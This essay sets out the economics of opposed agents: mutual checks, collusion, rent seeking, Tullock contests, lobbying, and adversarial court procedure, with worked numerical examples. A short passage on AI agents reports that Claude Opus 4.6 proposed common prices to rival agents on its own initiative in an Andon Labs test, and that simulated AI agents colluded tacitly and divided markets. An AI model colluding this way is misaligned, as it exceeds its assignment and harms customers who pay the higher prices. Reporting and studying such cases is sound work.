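# When Opposed Agents Check Each Other, Collude, or Destroy What They Share

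## Three ways a conflict between agents can end

Two agents are opposed on a matter when a gain for one is a loss for the other. An agent can be a person, a company, a government or a computer program, as long as it picks its actions to score as high as it can on some objective. A plaintiff and a defendant are opposed over the damages, and two supermarkets on one street are opposed over the customers who live there. Opposed agents may still agree about many other things; both supermarkets, for example, want the street to have parking.

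Societies tolerate conflicts of this kind, and often set them up deliberately, because they expect a useful result. Sometimes they get a mutual check, in which each side's effort offsets or exposes the other's and the decision ends up close to right. Rivals may also find that they do better by colluding, or coordinating at someone else's expense, as when the two supermarkets stop undercutting each other and shoppers pay more. Collusion is tacit if the rivals manage it without any agreement. The third possibility is that they keep fighting, and waste money or wreck something both of them need. The loss may fall on each side's own resources or on a commons, a resource such as a stock of fish that many can use, none controls, and heavy use can degrade.

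In many of these conflicts, the opposed agents try to influence a judge, the person or model that decides between them. Others, such as conflicts between fishing boats, have no judge. The outcomes can overlap. A lawsuit may end with exactly the right figure after the two sides have spent more than that on lawyers, so it is both a mutual check and a waste.

### Push and counter-push

Some arithmetic shows how that happens. Suppose a regulator has to set the rent that a new telephone company pays an established one for the use of its lines. Company A owns the lines and wants the rent high. Company B wants it low. Both know what rent the true costs would justify, and each can pay consultants to argue for a different figure. The decision lands at

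decision = truth + A's push − B's push

Each company gains an amount v for every unit that the decision moves its way. A push of size p costs it c × p² ÷ 2, so a slight exaggeration costs little, but the cost rises steeply as the exaggeration grows. Company A keeps pushing as long as pushing a little harder earns more than it costs. Extra push earns v per unit and costs c × p per unit, so A stops at p = v ÷ c. The same calculation gives B a push of the same size.

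With v = 10 and c = 1, each company pushes 10 and pays 50. The pushes cancel, so the rent is correct, but the two companies have lost a total of 100.

Neither company gains by stopping alone. If A stopped pushing while B continued, A would save 50 on consultants but lose 100 on the rent. If both stopped, the rent would be the same and each would save 50, but either could then net 50 by spending 50 to gain 100. Both pushing is therefore the equilibrium, the set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma because the equilibrium is worse for both players than another outcome they could reach together.

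If B's c doubles, perhaps because the best consultants already work for A, B's best push drops to 5, which costs B 25, while A still pushes 10 and pays 50. The two companies together spend 75, a quarter less than before, but the decision is now wrong by 5 units in A's favour. The companies' costs add up even when their pushes cancel. Someone who checks only the rent will therefore see no problem in the first case, and someone who checks only the spending will think the second is an improvement.

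| Case (v = 10) | A's push | B's push | Decision | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have c = 1 | 10 | 10 | truth | 100 |
| B's c doubles to 2 | 10 | 5 | truth + 5 | 75 |
| Both have c = 0.5 | 20 | 20 | truth | 200 |
| Both have c = 1, judge gives each push half weight | 5 | 5 | truth | 25 |

The third row shows that halving the cost of arguing, c, doubles total spending, because total spending is v² ÷ c when both sides have the same c. Both sides respond to the lower cost by arguing more, and each side's extra arguing cancels the gain the other hoped for.

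In the last row, the judge behaves differently. *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, by Emons and Fluet, models two parties who know the true value of the damages and an arbiter who understands their incentives and corrects for them. Each party can distort its evidence at a cost that rises with the square of the distortion. When the arbiter hears only one party, that party exaggerates by one unit and the arbiter subtracts it. The arbiter reaches the true value, but the party has still spent money on the distortion. It exaggerates exactly as much as it would before an arbiter who believed every word, because an honest report would be marked down anyway. When the arbiter hears both parties and averages their reports, each has half the influence and distorts by half a unit, so the combined cost of distortion falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

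Opposition can therefore reduce waste if the arbiter knows how easily each party can distort the evidence, but that is a demanding assumption. A regulator who knew that B's consultants cost twice as much as A's could correct for this by taking 5 off the rent, but without that knowledge would set the wrong rent in good faith.

### Why few conflicts are zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Chess is the standard example. Any change in the result that helps one player hurts the other by the same amount, so collusion can't benefit both players and mutual ruin is impossible.

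Opponents nearly always share some interests. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treated pure conflict as a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination but not in other wars. A union on strike wants higher wages from the employer but does not want to bankrupt it. Schelling called such interactions mixed-motive games, in which the players are rivals over some outcomes and share an interest in others. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the two men's Nobel prize, put almost all decisions that involve several people in this class. Schelling recalled that before reading *The Strategy of Conflict*, even John Strachey, a former British defence minister, had always thought of conflict and common interest as separable things that happened to coexist.

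In the telephone companies' dispute, the cost of fighting changes the total payoff. Considering only the rent, a one-unit increase gains A 10 and costs B 10. When the consultants' fees are included, the two payoffs sum to 0 if neither company pushes, −50 if one does and −100 if both do. The companies therefore share an interest in not paying consultants.

Outsiders also change the total. Suppose B can pass a higher rent on to its customers, and A quietly gives B a share of the extra revenue. Both companies then want a high rent, so their pushes add up instead of canceling. If each pushes by 10, the decision ends up 20 above the truth. The regulator may well take the agreement between two supposed rivals as confirmation. Schelling noted in a footnote that a conflict is no longer pure once a player can offer compensation or threaten damage. Compensation makes collusion possible, while threats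 can lead to ruin, since two sides that have irreversibly committed to incompatible demands may both get hurt.

Before Schelling, the economist Pigou had worked through a commercial version in *The Economics of Welfare*, in which large sellers advertise only to take customers from one another. He thought the fight might end in an alliance, and so in a monopoly, or that equal efforts might cancel out and leave the industry exactly where it would have been without them. He compared the spending to national armaments, and cited a memorandum to a 1908 railway conference, whose author complained that well-paid railway officers spent much of their time scheming to win traffic for their own line instead of working out how to run it economically. One of Pigou's remedies was an agreement among competitors not to advertise, like the one barristers and doctors kept. But rivals who can agree on advertising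 can probably agree on prices too.

### Madison and Hardin

The best-known statement of the hopeful view of rivalry is *The Federalist 51*, which Madison wrote in February 1788 as part of the campaign for the United States Constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but the internal evidence points to Madison.) Madison argued that a government stays within bounds when each branch has the legal means to resist the others and its members have a personal motive to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He did not expect the branches to stay balanced on their own. The legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers elected in different ways and to strengthen the executive. He also took precautions against collusion. He wanted members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment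 and pay, and he argued that an unjust majority is hard to assemble in a large country with many different interests. In the terms of the telephone example, he wanted roughly equal pushes and no side payments. He said little about cost, though he conceded that keeping the branches separate would involve "some additional expence."

In *Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Hardin (1968) described how rational agents can ruin what they share without quarreling. In a pasture open to all, a herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly all the gain from selling it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share that damage. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin took the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd and extended it to pollution, where people pollute the commons because their share of the damage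 is less than the cost of cleaning up. He opened the essay with the nuclear arms race, in which each side steadily lost security as its military power grew.

Hardin proposed private property for resources that can be fenced, and coercive laws or taxes for those that can't. His critics answer that he left out regulation by the users themselves. Many communities have regulated access to a shared resource and used it prudently without collapse, according to the Wikipedia article *Tragedy of the commons*, and Elinor Ostrom received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for demonstrating this. Hardin's arithmetic holds for a pasture that anyone may enter and nobody governs, but many real pastures have limits on who may enter or rules for their use.

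### Four questions to ask of any rivalry

AI agents now take part in such conflicts. Some negotiate supplier contracts and close deals for companies, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). In the AI company Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees sent agents to haggle over books for them. In reruns of the market, an agent's results depended more on its underlying model than on its instructions. This looks like the case of unequal c, in which the agent with the better model can push with less effort. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes collusion in a test by the firm Andon Labs, where Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents on its own initiative and later noted that its coordination had worked. The research is still limited. Simulations of AI agents with competing profit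 goals have produced tacit collusion and divided markets, but many of them involve only two agents and a fixed set of moves, according to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026).

Four questions cover most of the details that determine whether opposed agents check each other, collude or waste what they share.

Contests differ in what the effort produces. The telephone consultants only affect who gets the rent. A lawyer who finds a missing document also affects who wins, but moves the decision towards the truth, so part of that spending buys accuracy. AI debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge, relies on the lawyer's kind of effort. Much lobbying is closer to the consultants' kind, and economists measure its waste by rent dissipation, the share of a prize's value that the contestants together spend trying to win it.

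The outcome depends partly on who judges. With the same two companies and the same stakes, total spending was 100 under one regulator and 25 under another who gave half as much weight to each attempt to influence the decision. A judge who cannot tell that arguing costs one side less than the other will gradually favour that side. Where there is no judge, as on Hardin's pasture, the agents' choices directly determine the result.

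Rivals who bear the losses from their own conflict have a reason to seek a truce. That reason weakens or disappears when the losses fall on others, such as telephone customers or people who will want fish in twenty years.

Whether a truce lasts depends partly on whether the rivals will meet again. Suppose the regulator resets the rent every year, and A and B have an unspoken understanding that neither will push. A company that breaks it gains 50 this year. If the other then pushes every later year, the cheat does best to push too, and loses 50 a year from then on. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next period's payoff relative to this one's. The later losses are worth 50 × d ÷ (1 − d) today, which is more than the 50 gained whenever d is above one half. Fairly patient companies can therefore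 keep the truce, provided that the contest has no known last round and each can see what the other does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences listed conditions that make such cooperation harder to sustain: many players, rare meetings, a short horizon, a high chance that the relationship will end, and delay in observing what others have done.

The same conditions apply to farmers who share a grassland and firms that keep a price high. Repetition helps both groups keep their agreements, but only the firms' agreement comes at their customers' expense. Even the telephone truce is harmless only if the regulator can find the true cost without evidence from the two companies. If it relied on them, it would have to guess the cost when they stayed silent.

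## Lobbying for a fixed prize: how much of it the rivals burn

The telephone companies fought over a figure that their consultants could raise or lower by degrees, but lobbyists often compete for something that only one of them can have, such as an import licence or a protected monopoly. Economists call such a prize a rent, a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not provide. (This is unrelated to the rent for telephone lines.) Until the late 1960s, economists generally treated the prize as a transfer from consumers to the winner, and so not as a loss to society. They paid little attention to what the rivals spent trying to win it.

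### How the chase came to count as a cost

In the 1950s, economists began to measure the harm that monopolies and tariffs do. They mainly counted the purchases people give up when prices rise, and their estimates were tiny. Arnold Harberger put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07% of national product, and most estimates for European tariffs were below 0.2%. Gordon Tullock tried to explain these small figures in his 1967 paper *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. The paper opens with a warning from a colleague, Robert Mundell, that people would conclude economics had ceased to matter unless someone re-examined the tools behind these studies.

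Tullock thought the studies missed the cost of getting the monopoly. He later illustrated this in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003) with a firm that would earn $100 in monopoly profit if its competitors left the industry, and that can force them out by investing $99. The firm invests the $99 and reports a profit of $1, so a statistician who looks at profits will think the monopoly hardly matters, although $99 of resources went into creating it. Tullock was most interested in firms that make this kind of investment in government protection.

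Tullock compared lobbying to theft. Stolen money only changes hands, but the thief spends time and tools on taking it and the victim spends money on keeping it. Tullock measured this waste against a world in which nobody has a reason to steal or to guard against stealing. A critic writing for the Independent Institute objected that locks are not obviously a waste, since they cost less than having the police guard every home around the clock, which is true as long as there are thieves. Three journals rejected Tullock's paper before the *Western Economic Journal* took it, and by his account nobody responded.

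Anne Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), reached the same idea, apparently without having seen Tullock's paper, and gave rent seeking its name. She studied import licences. When a government caps imports, a licence holder can buy at the world price and sell at the higher domestic price. How firms compete for licences depends on how officials hand them out:

- If officials allocate licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm may build plant that it will never need for production.
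- If they allocate them in proportion to applications, too many wholesalers go into business, each too small to be efficient.
- If they decide case by case, firms travel to the capital, move their offices there, pay bribes or hire officials' relatives.

A bribe by itself only moves money from one person to another. But bribes make government jobs worth competing for, so Krueger also counted the extra education and spells of unemployment that people accept to get those jobs.

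For India in 1964, Krueger valued the rents at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income. Import licences accounted for about 70% of the total. For Turkey in 1968, she had prices for a sample of goods covering about a tenth of imports. These goods cost 547 million lira before duties and 1,443 million after duties and landing charges, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. She allowed the wholesalers a 50% markup and attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences. Applying the same ratio to all imports, she estimated that the licences were worth about 15% of GNP.

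These figures measure the value of the prizes. To estimate the waste, Krueger built a model in which people leave farming to compete for licences until the average income from trading and competing falls to the farm wage. The value of the licences then equals the farm wages that the unsuccessful competitors gave up, which is roughly the value of the food they would have grown. She noted that the estimates count as waste only if people do compete for the rents. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) covered more kinds of government control, again assumed that the resources used in competing were worth as much as the rents, and put the total at 30–45% of GNP for 1980–81.

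If rivals use up the prize by competing for it, some familiar advice about competition stops working. Krueger noted that giving one importer a monopoly will generally leave a country with more real income than letting many importers compete for licences, because nobody wastes effort competing. But a monopoly openly favours one firm, so letting everybody compete looks fairer.

### Tullock's contest

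How much of a prize would rivals actually spend? Tullock published a model in 1980 that gives an answer. Each of n players spends some amount x on trying to win a prize worth V, and nobody gets the money back. The chance that player i wins is

xᵢʳ ÷ (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

With r = 1 this is a raffle, in which a player who buys a third of the tickets has a one-in-three chance.

To find the equilibrium, suppose that all the players spend the same x and that one of them considers spending a little more. Differentiating the formula at that point shows that each extra unit raises its chance of winning by r(n − 1) ÷ (n²x). The extra unit is therefore worth V times that amount, and it costs 1. The player stops where the two are equal:

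x = r(n − 1)V ÷ n²

Together, the n players spend r(n − 1)V ÷ n. Dividing by V gives the share of the prize's value they spend, called rent dissipation, which is r(n − 1) ÷ n. With V = 100 and r = 1, two players spend 25 each, or 50 in all, while ten players spend 9 each, or 90 in all.

| Total spent on a prize of 100 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 players | 33 | 67 | formula fails |
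| 10 players | 45 | 90 | formula fails |

The formula holds as long as r is at most n ÷ (n − 1), which is 2 for two players, 1.5 for three and about 1.1 for ten. At that limit, the players together spend the whole prize, and each only breaks even. Above it, players who followed the formula would spend more than they could expect to win. With two players and r = 3, for example, each would spend 75 for an even chance at 100, and would do better to spend nothing. But if one player spends nothing, the other can win by spending almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to compete again. No fixed level of spending is therefore stable, and in equilibrium the players vary their spending at random. According to *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017), expected total spending still never exceeds the prize.

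The exponent r measures how decisive spending is. A player who outspends a single rival by 20% wins 55% of the time when r = 1, 59% when r = 2 and 86% when r = 10. When r = 0, spending has no effect and nobody spends. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins and the losers still pay. Two equal players competing for 100 then each pick an amount at random between 0 and 100. Together they spend 100 on average, but the total in any one round can fall anywhere between 0 and 200.

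In lobbying, r depends mostly on the official who awards the prize. If spending barely sways the official, the rivals will spend little. That is a clear gain when the money would have bought only influence, but if it would also have bought evidence, the official loses information.

### Unequal rivals

So far every player has valued the prize equally. Suppose instead that it is worth 100 to one player and 20 to the other, with r = 1. Hillman and Long show that total spending is the product of the two values divided by their sum, or 2,000 ÷ 120, which is about 17. The player with the higher value spends 13.9 and the other spends 2.8, so the first wins five times out of six. The second player has little reason to spend much on a prize it values at 20, and the first needs to spend only enough to stay well ahead. A third player who valued the prize at less than the total spending of about 17 would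 not enter.

The stronger player may even prefer the contest to a coin toss for the prize. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, calculates that it does better by fighting if it values the prize at more than about 2.4 times what its rival does. Here the stronger player expects to gain 69 from the contest and only 50 from the coin toss, while the weaker player expects less than 1 from the contest and 10 from the coin toss. Replacing lobbying with a lottery would save 17, but the stronger player, who can afford the most lobbying, would resist the change.

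Decisiveness also has a different effect between unequal rivals, where it can reduce spending. In an all-pay auction with the same values, the stronger player never bids more than 20, and the weaker one stays out four times in five. Together they spend 12 on average, compared with 17 in the raffle. Between equals, moving from the raffle to the auction raises total spending from 50 to an average of 100.

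### What raises or lowers the waste

Halving the cost of arguing doubled total spending in the telephone example. The same change in Tullock's contest leaves total spending unchanged, because each player buys twice as much lobbying. The telephone companies could always move the rent further by arguing more, whereas in Tullock's contest the prize is fixed and only relative effort matters.

The share of the prize that rivals spend does depend on how their costs rise with effort. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, divide the usual share by the elasticity of cost, which is the percentage by which a player's cost rises when its effort rises by 1%. If cost grows with the square of effort, the elasticity is 2, and two equal players together spend 25 on a prize of 100 instead of 50, because each faces steeply rising costs before it has made much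 effort. A lobbyist might face such costs after meeting the sympathetic officials, when only the hostile ones are left to persuade.

That result doesn't carry over to contests in which spending works as a signal. Suppose an official can't observe which firm is best, but good firms can prepare an impressive application at lower cost. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) find that, under a standard form of cost, making the application harder doesn't change the share of the benefit that applicants waste. They prepare less elaborate applications and spend as much as before. The share depends on how steeply the reward rises with perceived quality, compared with how quickly the cost falls for better applicants. In one case, a tournament with N candidates and a single prize, the share is (N − 1) ÷ N, the same as in Tullock's raffle.

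Rivals can also use up the value of a prize by searching for a winning entry. In *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026), each player pays for one random draw after another, as a firm might pay for a series of prototypes, and the best draw that anyone submits wins. If the number of draws is unlimited, total spending equals the prize on average, however many players there are. Suppose the prize is 100 and a draw costs 1. With two players, each keeps drawing until they get a draw in the top 2%, which takes 50 draws on average. With ten players, each stops at a draw in the top 10%, which takes 10 draws on average. Total spending averages 100 in both cases. If the rules limit the number of draws, the players keep part of the prize.

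Unlike a lobbyist's spending, this spending produces a good prototype. The two patient players also produce a slightly better one than the ten hasty players do, and Ozdenoren and Erkurt conclude that a sponsor who sets no limit on draws should admit only two players.

Many fights over privilege last for years and go through many rounds. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two players who fight a series of small contests for one final prize. After a lucky early win, the player who is behind sees little chance of catching up and spends less, so the leader can ease off too. Under a best-of-many rule, or in a tug-of-war where the winner must get a certain number of wins ahead, spending stays well below the value of the prize even if the series is very long.

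The result changes if a player has to win some number of battles in a row. A single defeat then wipes out the leader's streak, so the leader keeps spending and the other player always has a reason to fight on. As the required streak gets longer, total spending approaches the value of the whole prize. Deng and colleagues trace the difference to whether the order of wins matters. When only the number of wins counts, an early lead keeps its value and both sides spend less. They find that rivals spend nearly the whole prize where leads are temporary, including in a tug-of-war that chance events sometimes reset. By this reasoning, a rule that frequently reopens a settled privilege could increase what rivals spend lobbying for it.

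### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can fix the prize, the number of players and the rule for winning, then compare what people spend with the equilibrium. People typically spend more. Dickson and colleagues describe experiments in which the players together spent more than the prize was worth. If two equal players compete for 100 in a raffle, each spends 25 in equilibrium. To spend more than the prize, they would have to average more than 50 each.

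Proposed explanations for the overspending include the pleasure of winning, systematic mistakes and impulsiveness. Comparing two contest designs gives some evidence about the first. In a winner-take-all contest, a player who does 40% of the spending has a 40% chance of winning the whole prize. In a share contest, the same player receives 40% of the prize, and nobody wins or loses outright. Dickson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less in share contests than in winner-take-all ones, but still more than theory predicts. That fits the idea that people spend extra for the thrill of winning and that something else also contributes. The evidence is weak, however, because other experiments comparing the two formats seem to conflict with this one.

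Dickson and colleagues propose a different account that would also explain why lobbyists appear to spend too little. They assume that people value each extra dollar of prize less than the one before, and weigh the prize separately from the cost of effort. If the value of a prize grows with its square root, quadrupling the prize only doubles spending, so the share of the prize that the players waste falls by half. Small laboratory prizes then attract more spending than they are worth, and huge political prizes attract much less. The weak point is the assumption that people weigh prize and effort separately. This makes sense for an employee who lobbies with a firm's money and gets the credit, or when the prize arrives years after the effort. It is less convincing for someone in a laboratory who spends dollars to win dollars, unless they also enjoy winning.

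### Becker's case for pressure groups

Tullock saw political competition as a source of waste, whereas Gary Becker argued in 1983 that it limits waste. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) compares the two views. In Becker's model, one group lobbies for a transfer and taxpayers lobby against it. A tax that raises a dollar costs taxpayers more than a dollar, because they also lose by changing their behavior to avoid it. For similar reasons, the dollar is worth less than a dollar to the recipients. Taxpayers therefore have more reason to fight, and their advantage is greater when the policy is more wasteful. Becker concluded that only fairly efficient transfers survive.

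Tullock's formula can be used to test this because, as Hillman and Ursprung point out, it resembles Becker's way of turning pressure into influence. Suppose a transfer is worth 90 to the recipients and costs the taxpayers 120. With r = 1, the taxpayers block it 57% of the time. If a less efficient version costs them 200, they block it 69% of the time, so competition works against the more wasteful policy, as Becker held. But the two sides' combined spending rises from 51 to 62, because the taxpayers have more to lose.

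Becker left that spending out of the social cost. He conceded in 1985 that a full measure of efficiency should subtract it, and added that the groups would gain if they all agreed to spend less. He suggested that limits on campaign contributions might be attempts at such an agreement. Hillman and Ursprung therefore think he reached his favourable verdict only by omitting this spending.

A second objection is that Becker's argument needs every group to be organised and active, as Toke Aidt showed in 2003. Taxpayers are tempted to stay passive, and in Aidt's model the temptation is strongest when the policy is most wasteful, so inefficient policies can win. Becker's argument looks soundest for disputes between two well-organised industries and weakest for disputes between an industry and the general public.

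### Why lobbyists seem to spend so little

By 1972 Tullock had noticed a problem with his own theory. Privileges in the United States were worth a great deal, but people seemed to spend very little pursuing them. Economists call this the Tullock paradox.

Some of the gap may come from the difficulty of counting. Governments have little reason to collect figures on the favours they grant, and the winners usually attribute their success to their own effort and competence. Researchers have had to rely on indirect signs, such as the number of lawyers in a capital city or of expensive restaurants and golf courses where officials and lobbyists can meet. A register of lobbying fees would also leave out the surplus factory capacity that Krueger described. Better counting might narrow the gap, but nobody has shown that it would close it.

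Tullock's favourite explanation was that voters punish politicians for obvious gifts, so politicians hide them. In his example, a government that wants to reward bus drivers can't hand them money, so it subsidises routes that few passengers use, which creates more jobs for drivers. Suppose this costs taxpayers 100, of which the drivers gain 20 and the other 80 is spent running nearly empty buses. People will compete only for the 20. In a raffle, two equal rivals would together spend 10 on it, a tenth of what the policy costs. Lobbying spending is low because most of the money is wasted on the buses, so low spending is poor evidence that a policy is efficient.

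Tullock's other explanation was free-riding. Groups do most of the lobbying in democracies, and a member benefits from a favourable law whether or not they helped pay for it. If two groups of 1,000 people compete, and each person would gain 100 if their side won, the prize is worth 100,000 to either group. Two individuals competing for 100,000 in a raffle would spend 50,000 between them. But if the members of each group decide separately what to give, the two groups together spend only 50, because each member weighs the cost against a personal gain of 100.

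Group size does not affect this total. Corchón notes that larger groups do put in more effort if each member's cost rises steeply with effort, since many people can then each do a little. Even so, when cost grows with the square of effort, the total cost in this example is only 25. Free-riding is therefore enough to explain very low spending by large, loose groups. It explains much less about a trade association with few members and compulsory dues, which can behave more like a single player.

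Rivals may also hold back because they dislike risk or value the prize unequally. Hillman and Long add that lobbyists rarely know how many rivals they face. When extra spending brings diminishing returns (r below 1), this uncertainty makes them spend less than they would if they knew the number. When r is somewhat above 1, the same uncertainty can lead them to spend as much as the prize is worth.

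Tullock's two explanations depend on democratic institutions. In an autocracy, a lobbyist may need to persuade only the ruler or someone close to the ruler, and often seeks a private favour that no one else can share, so Hillman and Ursprung expect to find most of the missing rent seekers in autocracies. Autocrats also have less need to hide the favours they grant, and could raise the bus drivers' pay without making them drive empty buses.

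## Opposing lawyers before a court: accuracy and its price

A trial lawyer may spend money finding a witness who saw what happened, whereas much of a lobbyist's spending buys only influence. The adversarial trial depends on that difference, and is perhaps the oldest institution that relies on opposed advocates to inform a judge. In its English and American form, each side finds and presents its own evidence, and the judge rules on what the court may hear but does not look for facts. Under the inquisitorial procedure of continental Europe, Japan and Latin America, the judge actively helps produce the evidence. Economists compare the two systems by how accurate their judgments are and how much everyone spends to reach them.

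### What a judge can learn from one party

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional view that rivals competing to persuade a judge will bring out everything relevant. They found that this depends heavily on the judge, who may not need the competition at all. They assumed the parties' information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but can't forge one.

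Suppose a plaintiff has lost some multiple of 10 between 0 and 100 and has receipts that prove the exact amount. The judge initially thinks every amount is equally likely. A naive judge who sees no receipts awards the average, 50. A plaintiff who lost 80 will therefore show the receipts, while one who lost 30 will withhold them and collect 50.

A sceptical judge reasons that a plaintiff who lost 100 would show the receipts, so one who stays silent must have lost 90 or less. But then a plaintiff who lost 90 also does better by showing the receipts than by being grouped with people who lost less, so silence means a loss of 80 or less. The same reasoning repeats until the judge takes silence to mean no loss at all. Every plaintiff with a real loss therefore shows the receipts, and the judge learns the truth from a single self-interested party.

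This works only if the judge knows that the receipts exist and which way the plaintiff wants the award to move. If some plaintiffs have lost their receipts in a fire, awarding nothing to everyone without receipts is unjust to them, but awarding something also rewards plaintiffs who are hiding a small loss.

The naive judge reaches the right award once there is also a defendant with copies of the receipts. If the loss is 80, the plaintiff shows the receipts to get more than 50, and if it is 30, the defendant shows them to pay less. Whenever the naive guess is wrong, one of the two gains by correcting it. Opposed parties can therefore make up for a judge's lack of skill and background knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can have the same effect when the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. A mistake then lowers their combined welfare, so at least one of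 them gains by correcting it.

Competition between the parties is not enough to inform a court if their interests are only partly opposed. Two companies may fight over the royalty on a patent that both know is invalid. If the patent keeps other firms out of the market, neither company wants the court to discover this, and a judge who believes whatever they agree on will set a royalty on an invalid patent.

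### When competing persuaders reveal less

Rivals sometimes reveal less than they would if they colluded. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows this with an example of two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if they think it is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can either publish test results that show every patient whether its drug will work for them, or publish nothing.

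If neither publishes, the cautious patients buy nothing and each company sells to 25% of all patients. If both publish, each sells to 34%, because some cautious patients learn that a drug works for them. But a company that publishes alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, because four patients in five learn that the published drug won't work for them, and those who always buy something switch to the rival's. Each company does better by staying silent whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would publish, and patients would be better off.

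The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each would want to publish the other's failures, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed to leave an audience no less informed than collusion would, whatever the persuaders want, only if each persuader can produce on its own any result that is more informative. This requires that no persuader control information the others can't reach.

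Courts come closer to this condition when a lawyer can cross-examine the other side's witnesses and demand its documents. The condition fails when a company alone knows what is in its files. The theorem also assumes that information costs nothing to produce and that the audience can process all of it without effort. A party to a real lawsuit can drown out a rival's evidence with useless messages, which Gentzkow and Kamenica point out is impossible in their model.

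### Why two partisans may dig harder

These models assume that someone already has the facts, but in most cases someone has to find them. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares one neutral investigator with two partisans when searching takes effort that the judge can't observe, and the judge can tie pay only to the final decision.

Suppose an investigator can look for evidence for the plaintiff, for the defendant, or for both. Each search costs 10 and succeeds 30% of the time. If only one kind of evidence turns up, the judge rules for that side. If both turn up, they cancel out, and the judge leaves things as they are, just as if neither had been found. An investigator who was paid for that outcome could collect the money by doing no work, so the pay has to depend on a ruling for one side or the other.

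A neutral investigator who searches for only one kind of evidence produces such a ruling 30% of the time. Searching for both kinds raises the chance only to 42%, because the second discovery sometimes cancels the first. Each search takes effort worth 10, so the judge must offer a reward of about 83 to make the extra 12 points worthwhile. The investigator then receives 35 on average for effort worth 20. Two advocates, each paid only when their own side wins, cost the judge less. Each wins 21% of the time, so a reward of about 48 is enough, and the judge pays the two of them a total of 20 on average.

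If a search succeeds 60% of the time, the neutral investigator's second search lowers the chance of a ruling from 60% to 48%. One person will then not look for both kinds of evidence for any reward of this kind, but two advocates will still look for one kind each. An advocate doesn't risk spoiling an earlier discovery, because finding the opposing evidence is someone else's job. The argument is weaker for a salaried judge who investigates out of professional pride or under close supervision and so needs no reward for finding something.

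Theorists disagree about whether the adversarial or the inquisitorial procedure gets closer to the truth overall. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when an investigating arbitrator would be, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000) concludes that neither is always better. In their model, the parties know more than a neutral inquisitor, but the judge compares only each side's most favourable piece of evidence, while the inquisitor averages everything it finds.

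### Hearing two parties, one or none

All this assumes that nobody can falsify evidence. In Emons and Fluet's model the parties can do so, but the arbiter corrects for it. Distortion costs 0.5 if the arbiter hears one party, and 0.25 in total if the arbiter hears both and the plaintiff overstates the damages while the defendant understates them.

Each party also pays a fixed cost to appear. The total loss is 0.5 plus one fixed cost if the arbiter hears one party, and 0.25 plus two fixed costs if the arbiter hears both. If the arbiter hears neither, the parties spend nothing, but the arbiter decides on a first guess and society bears the expected harm from errors. The best choice depends on how large that harm is.

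| Harm from guessing | Fixed cost per party | Loss, hearing nobody | Loss, hearing one | Loss, hearing both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.45 | both |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.05 | one |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.45 | nobody |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | both |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.27 | nobody |

In the fourth row, hearing one party is worse than hearing nobody, because a party who speaks alone wastes so much on exaggeration. In the last row, too little is at stake to justify even cheap testimony.

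The arbiter can reduce the distortion by promising to read the reports only some of the time, since exaggerating is less useful if the report may go unread. Overworked judges may do this unintentionally. Emons and Fluet mention that judges in Italy tend not to read all the evidence, and that the judge in a criminal case over the bankruptcy of the airline Swissair admitted to not having read all of a contract at issue.

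Letting the parties speak in turn can do even better. Suppose the defendant hears the plaintiff's figure before answering and responds to any exaggeration by understating the damages. If the arbiter then sides with the defendant whenever the plaintiff's figure is higher, the plaintiff gains nothing by exaggerating, and both tell the truth. Only the fixed costs would remain, so in the second row of the table, hearing both would cost 0.8 and become the best choice. But there is still an equilibrium in which both exaggerate, and it is unclear why the parties would settle on the honest one.

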